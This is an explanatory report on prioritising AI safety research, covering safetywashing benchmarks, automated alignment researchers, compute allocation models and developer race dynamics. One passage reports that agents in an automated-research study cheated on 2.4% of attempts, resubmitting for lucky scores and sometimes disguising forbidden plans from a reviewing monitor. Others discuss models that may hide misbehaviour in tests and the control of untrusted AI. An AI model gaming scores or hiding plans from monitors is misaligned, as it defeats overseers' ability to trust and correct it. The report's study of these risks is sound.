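A funder worried about such exceptions needs a way to choose safety projects with fewer side effects. One approach is to consider the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

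*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on this idea by Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) and gives an example. AI forecasting might predict when and how malicious actors will use biological weapons. If good forecasting arrives before AI that helps to make such weapons, defenders are better prepared at every level of danger. The reverse order creates a period of greater risk, even though both technologies exist in the end. Some technologies are both protective and dangerous. A system that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so what matters is who gets to use it first.

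In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika ask researchers to measure both how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising images. A method that raises only the safety metric clearly helps, but its effect on overall safety is unclear if it also raises capabilities. They call these capability gains "capabilities externalities". They propose that safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have anyway, and that particularly cautious researchers should aim for almost no capability gain.

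RLHF does poorly by this standard. Users prefer smarter models, so a model trained on their preferences about summaries and computer code becomes more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. On truthfulness, they count making a model more accurate as capability research and say safety researchers should work on honesty and calibration. Anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs or behaviour, does better. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but researchers have also found ways to improve it with little effect on accuracy.

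One objection is that some long-term safety problems cannot be studied without more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers have plenty of neglected problems to work on now, and can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and use the results when they come. This argument is convincing for a single researcher but less useful to anyone deciding how fast the whole field should go, because it depends on somebody else building those systems.

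The proposal also lacks a common unit for comparing safety gains with capability gains. Suppose one method raises resistance to attacks by 10 points and mathematics scores by 2, while another raises resistance by 5 points and leaves mathematics unchanged. Which is better depends on how much danger a 2-point gain in mathematics adds, and no benchmark measures that. Developers also have no commercial reason to use a method that adds no capability, so such a method may score well on the ratio but protect very few people.

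### Testing whether a safety benchmark measures capability

Researchers can only make these comparisons if their safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. Richard Ren and colleagues checked this in *Safetywashing*. Their test has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a set of capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and analysed 26 chat models and 27 base models (pretrained models without chat training) separately.
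2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's weighted total is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, with higher always meaning safer, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

In symbols, if *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, then

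Capability score of model *i* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If two lists rank five models in the same order except that two neighbours swap places, then Σ*d*² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%.

A single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that was good at one of the 12 tests was usually good at the others. Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety benchmark with the computing used to train the models. They treat any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation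 of 81.5%. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about text chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
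| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science (used in research on supervising AI) | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
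| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose closely with capability, so a developer could improve them simply by training a larger model. By contrast, more capable models were more sycophantic and did somewhat worse against jailbreaks. The strongest negative correlation was on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous subjects. This was the least surprising result, because correct answers count against the model, so one that knows more biology will nearly always score worse.

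The choice of metric can matter more than the property. Calibration scored on one metric, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, but on another, the Brier score, the figure was 95.5%. The Brier score can be split into two parts, and a lower total is better. If a model always states a confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, then

Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

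Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that claims 90% confidence and is right 99% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a much better score, about 0.008 + 0.010 = 0.018. The Brier score is therefore reasonable for comparing calibration methods on one model, but misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

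Results reported as safety findings can largely reflect general capability. The bias test BBQ has an ambiguous version, in which the text doesn't contain the answer, and a version with enough context to answer correctly. The version with context is largely a reading test, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators included it as a contrast to the ambiguous version, but according to *Safetywashing*, Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result. The paper also suggests that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

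A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with capability. A medical model that repeats misconceptions can hurt patients even if a larger model would repeat fewer. Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They advise leaving such properties to the growth of capability because safety effort is scarce. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their summary for the online alignment community, adds that safety may get only a small compute budget once AI automates AI research, and that using it on something close to maximising intelligence would be a mistake. The weakness of this advice is that a problem may shrink with scale but still be too large when a company deploys the system. For example, a 1% failure rate that is acceptable in a chatbot can be disastrous in a power station.

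The correlations also depend on which models are tested, so someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so a high correlation may be partly a result of successful safety work. One of the researchers agreed that correlations don't establish a causal or intrinsic connection and may not persist in later models, but called them a practical starting point. TruthfulQA had already become more correlated with capability as models improved, and the team thought it reasonable to expect the same of sycophancy.

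This test fits oddly with the team's stated ideal, which is to find training methods that make safety properties improve along with capability. If developers found a fix for sycophancy and applied it to all their best models, the correlation with capability would turn positive, and the test would then classify the sycophancy benchmark as prone to safetywashing. That classification would be a sensible guide to what to study next, but it would poorly describe how the problem was solved.

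The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for the systems of late 2026. In more recent agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, reliability improved much less than accuracy, which gives some support to the paper's general finding that some desirable properties improve with capability much more than others.

### How much safety research needs better models

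Several leaders of AI companies argue that safety research depends on progress in capabilities. Anthropic was founded partly on the belief that safety researchers must work on the most advanced, or "frontier", systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that it was "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

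*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) uses 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 to test whether safety research needs frontier models. A language model rated how much each central result depended on frontier capability, and there was enough evidence to score 477 of them. Of those, only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model. Another 32.9% benefited from stronger models but could have established their main point without the best one available, and the remaining 64.4% used weaker models or none.

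Dependence on strong models varied widely between subjects. All 43 papers on theory scored in the low range, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models. Evaluations depended more on strong models, as did research on controlling untrusted AI, which is hard to do with a model too weak to get around any controls. The most highly cited quarter of papers was also more dependent, with 7.3% needing a frontier model and 47.9% benefiting from stronger ones.

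These figures are evidence against the claim that safety researchers usually need the newest model. They are much less informative about whether safety research needs capability progress, because the study compared each paper with the frontier of its own time. A 2025 paper that used a two-year-old chatbot counts as not needing the frontier, but nobody could have written it in 2019. The share of papers in the low range fell from 88.0% for 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had become available, and then stayed roughly level. Safety research seems to have gained a lot from that advance without needing each later one as it arrived. A study of published papers also misses experiments that researchers never attempted because no suitable model existed.

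### Automated alignment research

More capable models can also help more directly, by doing the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) notes that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors and asks whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way. In an experiment released with it, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers.

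A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
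- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, received a score, shared it with the other agents and tried again.

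The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

Share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, a method that raises a score from 40% to 85% gains 45 of the 60 points between 40% and 100%, which closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed completely on one of them scored zero overall. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's performance in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

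Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved the models on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, the capability check covered only three areas and rejected a method only when the loss was statistically clear, so smaller losses and losses in other skills could have gone unnoticed. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

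For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in safety research had up to eight hours each to design a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

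Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing results. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and reported the best, which also inflates their score. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would come out about 5 points too high on average. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human benchmark is used. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average human method, but by Anthropic's account the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while passing the capability check. That may reflect the difficulty of getting a training method right the first time more than the quality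 of the ideas.

The agents also relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. In a single trial without the literature survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. But giving them a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

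In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. This result is the most relevant to the hope that each generation of AI will help to align the next, but it is easy to overstate because Sonnet optimised for the same audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

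### Why safety may be harder to automate

Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. A test can confirm that a program runs faster or solves more problems, but a model that stops misbehaving in tests may have improved or may have learned to hide the behaviour. If so, automated researchers would make quick progress on capabilities and slower or illusory progress on safety.

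Suppose, as an invented example, that agents make research ten times as fast where a test can check the result and don't speed up the rest. If tests can check 90% of capability research, that research takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 19% as long as before, so it goes more than five times as fast. If they can check only half of safety research, it takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% as long, so it goes less than twice as fast and falls behind capability research.

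The August study does not contradict this argument, because it targeted faults that public benchmarks already measure, and no benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has discovered. Its agents could test hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train, but the study notes that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case alignment may improve more slowly than capability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Chen and colleagues summarise it as arguing that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their mistakes through.

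Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but a few agents disguised forbidden plans from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Humans would find it much harder to detect cheating by a more determined agent if they had no benchmark to check its claims.

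Whether safety keeps pace therefore depends on how much of safety research can be made measurable, which nobody yet knows. Chan and colleagues propose that companies collect the missing data by testing AI systems separately on safety and capability research tasks, surveying both kinds of staff about how much AI speeds up their work, and running randomised trials with and without AI help. A large difference between the speedups in safety and capability research would be an early warning, even if both were getting faster.

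### Keeping safety ahead

Some laboratories say they will advance both capabilities and safety while keeping safety ahead. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024. According to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, the company intends to take this approach, and its website describes safe superintelligence as its one goal and one product. It has reportedly raised $8 billion.

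This is a stronger commitment than the one Altman made in 2023, when he wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. That ratio can improve while safety falls further behind. If capabilities advance by 10 units a year and safety by 1, the gap grows by 9 units a year. If safety speeds up to 2 units a year, the ratio doubles, but the gap still grows by 8. For safety to be ahead, a laboratory must be able to handle the systems it already has, and preferably the next ones.

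Safety and capability have no common unit, so the claim can be tested only if the laboratory says in advance what it would mean for safety to be ahead. It could specify which safeguards a system needs before it reaches a given level of ability, and then show that they work on a system at that level. The evidence would be better if outsiders ran the tests and if scores did not simply rise with capability. Headcount and computing budgets would help show whether the laboratory is trying, but a large safety team can still be behind. As Singh notes, testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no significant problem remains.

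The most informative evidence about a laboratory's commitment to keep safety ahead of capabilities would come from a case in which safety fell behind. If a safeguard failed a test and the laboratory stopped scaling up until it had a fix, outsiders would learn that the commitment affects its decisions. A laboratory that has never delayed its capability work may have kept safety ahead all along, or it may never have checked.

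## Competition for compute and competition between developers

A developer with a fixed number of chips can give safety research more of them only by taking them from something else. The chips could come from capability research, as people often assume they must, or from serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out which of the two a single developer would lose less by cutting. Rivals complicate the choice, because a developer that slows down may lose its lead.

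### Three uses for the same chips

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Capability, *F*, rises from 0, when a model can automate coding, to 1, when a model surpasses the best human experts. The developer divides its compute, *K*, into a share *x* for capability research, a share *s* for safety research and a share *i* for customers:

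*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

In the reference case the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Compute doubles every six months, and capability advances at the speed

Speed = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here φ(*F*) is the productivity of research using a model of capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The square root represents diminishing returns, so halving the research share cuts the speed by 29% rather than 50%. The reference case takes 18 months. Halving the research share would extend this to only about 22 months, because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

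Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05))

In the reference case, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, such as learning from studying models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling the share of compute devoted to safety from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

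Knowledge lowers every later risk of catastrophe, which in this model means a permanent loss of human control over AI:

Risk per month = (*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is state risk, the danger of using a system of a given capability for another month. Step risk, *k*, is the danger of training a more capable system, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Because of the last factor, every 0.69 units of knowledge halves all the risk still to come. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 units, which reduces later risks to 36% of what they would have been.

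Slowing down reduces risk only if what the developer learns in the extra time outweighs the longer exposure. Suppose a developer takes two months instead of one to cross some stage of capability, with a state risk of 2% a month and a step risk of 2% for the whole stage. If the developer learns nothing new, the total risk rises from 4% to 6% because the state risk lasts twice as long. Going slower makes this stage safer only if the knowledge gained cuts that 6% by more than a third.

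If *H* is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is 75% in the reference case. Gan then lets a regulator change the shares, provided that customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received from the service during the takeoff period. The table compares the reference case with three policies that each impose the full 11.5% loss.

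| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% | none |
| Customers give up compute throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | none |
| Customers give up compute early on | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% | none |
| Capability research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

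In the second row, safety research gets almost three times as much compute and every capability still arrives on its original date. Safety and capability advance together, with the extra compute taken from serving customers. Someone who looked only at the two kinds of research would miss this trade-off.

The third row does better because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

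The last row applies only if customers cannot use the chips that capability research no longer needs once it has reached the endpoint. If they can use them straight away, their share of compute jumps to 95% at the endpoint. Delaying the endpoint then deprives them of a lot of compute, so they lose less if the compute is taken from their own share during the takeoff period. If they cannot, a delay deprives them of little, and they lose less if the compute is taken from capability research. The two options are equal when customers' share after the endpoint is 63.5%.

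### Assumptions and results

The probabilities in the table are closer to inputs than to findings. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit that example's judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

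Nearly all of the benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were a quarter as productive as assumed and nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe in the reference case would be 97.9%, and a policy close to the one in the second row would lower that only to 96.8%. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking compute from capability research would also reduce risk by less than taking it from customers, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

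The comparison between the two sources of compute is less fragile in one respect, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the reference case is. If the reference risk is 25% instead of 75%, the break-even point is still 63.5%, and the best policy that takes compute from customers lowers the risk to about 14%. But the comparison does depend on how much compute goes to capability research. Above a share of 64%, each percentage point taken from research causes so little delay that the compute should come from research no matter how much customers could use. A large enough safety programme has the same effect, because customers value their remaining compute more as they have less of it.

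Capability spillovers from safety research let the regulator in this model move more compute to safety within the same limits, because the move causes less delay. Gan tries a version in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. A regulator who had to fix the shares without knowing about this spillover would end up with a risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Uncertainty about how productive safety research is matters much less, because the best split within the limits hardly changes across the cases Gan tried. This is a reason to measure spillovers before setting a quota for safety compute.

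### How much developers spend on safety

Direct measurements are rare. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute, and included a snapshot from inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. The share was about 12% for the part of that research led by AI.

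News reports disagree about what these numbers measure. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes them as the share of Anthropic's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring". That would be a narrower activity than safety research, and a share of a larger total than research compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agrees with Mint that they are shares of research compute. It adds that Anthropic considers them conservative and warns that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

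Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing helps estimate safety's share of all the company's compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, at most an estimated $0.64 billion to free access, and at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, to training, research and internal use. If safety received 6% of that $5.93 billion, it received about 4% of the total, slightly less than in Gan's reference case. The comparison is rough because the 6% comes from one week's chip use, while the spending covers six months.

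Gan concludes from the filing that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. But the figure falls to 66% without free access, and to about 62% if safety work is also excluded. That is just under the 64% at which the extra compute should come from research in any case. Some of the remaining 62% is internal use that may not be research, and Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64%. A second argument is based on Anthropic's statement that customers want more compute than it has. If Anthropic uses chips for research when it could rent them out, it presumably values the research more than the rental income, but part of that value is staying ahead of rivals, which is worth nothing to society as a whole.

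These shares also change quickly. By the estimates Gan cites, research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A regulator following the same rule could therefore have to take compute from research one year and from customers the next.

Public targets have been much higher than 6%. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to align superintelligent systems over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* cites press reports that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

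The share of developers' staff who work on safety is even harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI companies' spending, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, let alone identify the part spent on safety researchers.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of Anthropic's output fell steadily. One explanation offered in the post is that the company may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more. The count also treats a short post and a major paper as equal. Developers have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret, so even a perfect count could overstate the share of effort that goes to safety.

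### Cutting safety to win a race

A developer with no competitors would want to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy its business, but competition can override that motive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses how this can happen, and a two-developer version of its model takes only a few lines to state.

Each developer has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no catastrophe if it wins. Precautions slow a developer down, so the one with the higher value of skill minus safety wins. A developer gets 1 if it wins without a catastrophe, 1 − *e* if its rival does, and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where *e* measures how much the two dislike losing to each other.

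Suppose one developer has a lead in skill of Δ. Its rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level lower by Δ, which would give the rival a payoff of *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the rival *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore lets the leader win as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the rivals are less hostile, with *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 as well reduces the risk to 20%. If neither has a lead, both set safety to zero.

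Competition between AI developers can be modelled as a race with a single winner and no negotiation, in which safety work only slows a developer down. In reality, some safety work also makes a better product.

### When better safety research increases risk

Safety research can change how developers behave as well as how safe their systems are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a race in which developers buy compute and split it between safety and performance. In such races, cheaper safety can lead developers to take more risk, an effect usually called risk compensation. A developer that can reach its old level of safety for less money may spend the saving on performance, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

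A small invented game shows that the extra risk from rushing can exceed the original improvement in safety. Two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 60, but both get 0 if there is a catastrophe. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one rushes, that one wins. A careful developer causes no risk. Each developer that rushes causes a separate risk of catastrophe, which safety research lowers from 30% to 15%.

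| Risk from each developer that rushes | Payoff if both are careful | Payoffs if one rushes | Payoff if both rush | Outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 each | 70 for the one that rushes, 42 for the other | 39 each | Both are careful | 0% |
| 15% | 80 each | 85 for the one that rushes, 51 for the other | 58 each | Both rush | 28% |

Whatever the other does, each developer does better by being careful when rushing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and by rushing when the risk is 15%. Halving the risk through safety research therefore leads both to rush, which raises the overall chance of catastrophe from zero to 28% and leaves both worse off.

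The result in this example depends on whether the developers were already rushing. If both had been rushing when the risk from each was 30%, the same research would have cut the combined risk of catastrophe from 51% to 28%. Further research also helps. If it lowers the risk from each developer to 5%, both still rush, but the combined risk is about 10%. So risk compensation doesn't show that safety research is useless. It is most worrying when developers hold back mainly because they fear an accident, and a binding rule against rushing would remove the problem.

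### The prize for being first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the same takeoff model. Three developers each choose how much compute to put into capability research, while their safety shares stay at 5%. The first to finish has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. When they race, the takeoff takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

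Racing developers go faster for two reasons. Each bears only a third of the damage that its own speed may cause the group, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. To compare these reasons, Gan calculates that one more month of delay at racing speed would lower the sum of the monthly risks by 0.083. A developer that ignored the danger to its rivals and merely preferred earlier profits would refuse that month only if the reduction were below 0.0075, so the hope of taking the prize must account for the difference.

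When the risk of catastrophe under racing is 75%, removing the prize but leaving the danger shared closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When the racing risk is 25%, it closes 69%. The prize and the shared danger reinforce each other, so the effect of removing either one depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap at the higher racing risk and 44% at the lower.

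The model does not predict the 18 months, because Gan assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research and then worked out how much the prize would have to matter to make them do so. In the model, no prize would produce that behaviour if the takeoff took less than about 13 months or the racing risk were below about 12%. The common rule is not the best policy for society, because it counts only what the developers stand to gain or lose and leaves out everyone else who would have benefited from advanced AI during the extra 51 months.

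Most of the reduction in risk comes from giving researchers more time. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Five times as much safety compute makes learning about 1.6 times as fast, while the common rule gives researchers almost four times as long to learn. Under the rule, they would end with 5.9 units of knowledge instead of 1.6, which would cut the final risks to 0.3% of their unprotected level instead of 21%.

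That result assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive whether the available models are weak or strong. If safety researchers mostly wait for better models to study, they would learn much less from 51 extra months. Most published safety research does not need the newest model, but the work that does may matter more than its share suggests. The comparison is therefore useful for showing what its assumptions imply, but it is weak evidence about how long the world should take.

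A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Anthropic's stated position fits this. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged, though audits may reduce risk in other ways.

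In the model, developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research adds. Gan notes that real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

### Whether a leader can spend its lead on safety

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing reduces the safety progress made by the time developers reach each level of capability, and that it also makes existing safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, which help only if a developer will stop when a system fails. Methods for controlling untrusted systems work only up to some level of capability, so they too eventually depend on a developer's willingness to hold back.

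A common reply is that a developer or country should race first and be careful later, because once it is far enough ahead, it can test and repair its systems without being overtaken. The race between two developers supports this reply, since a larger lead allows more safety. So does Gan's allocation model, in which the developer may fall up to 12 months behind schedule before a rival catches up. But the best policies in the model's main cases used at most 5.5 of those months, so the limit on customers' losses mattered more than the lead.

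The reply depends on the leader having a lead it can give up. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons why it may not. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up. Rivals can also train systems on the leader's outputs or steal its models. Leading AI companies generally rate only 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale whose top level would stop the best-resourced states. A country that feared permanent domination might also sabotage the leader's data centres. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly.

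The leader must also stop racing once it is ahead. This is hard for an organisation that has spent years treating speed as its main goal, and it requires knowing both how dangerous its own systems are and how far behind its rivals are. If it overestimates a rival, it will keep racing when it could stop without losing its lead. A country that also wants to use its lead to gain military superiority will have less of that lead left for safety.

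*Against racing to AGI* illustrates the incentives with a table of payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, which the paper lowers to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. Even with the lower payoff, each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0).

The advice changes only if mutual racing is worse than losing, which the paper mentions as a possibility because extinction may be worse than domination by an adversary. If mutual racing were worth −1, each side would do better to hold back when its rival races, though it would still prefer to be the only one racing. If mutual racing is not worse than losing, the case against racing depends on changing what the rival does. The paper therefore relies heavily on the claim that one country's decision to race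 makes others more likely to race, and that cooperation and deterrence can have the opposite effect.

### Moving resources instead of stopping

The pauses of 2026 briefly halted development at some companies. Some proposals would shift effort instead. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed moving resources from the riskiest research to safety and wider use of AI. The same month, the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on the models used for research, and a monthly cap on risk.

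Shifting resources has an economic advantage over stopping because the chips stay in use. In Gan's terms, it lowers the research share and raises the other two, so capability advances more slowly, safety knowledge grows faster and customers receive more service. It does not reduce the state risk of systems already in use, and wider use could increase that risk by giving them more opportunities to do harm. Slower progress also makes people wait longer for better models. A shift aimed at the riskiest research could do better than a general cut, but only if someone can identify that research in advance. Gan's model cannot be used to estimate how much better, because it treats all capability research as one activity.

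A minimum safety share would also be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool instead of by workload, and that its 6% figure relies on best-effort labels. A regulator who set a minimum today would rely on labels that developers choose themselves, which would invite safetywashing.

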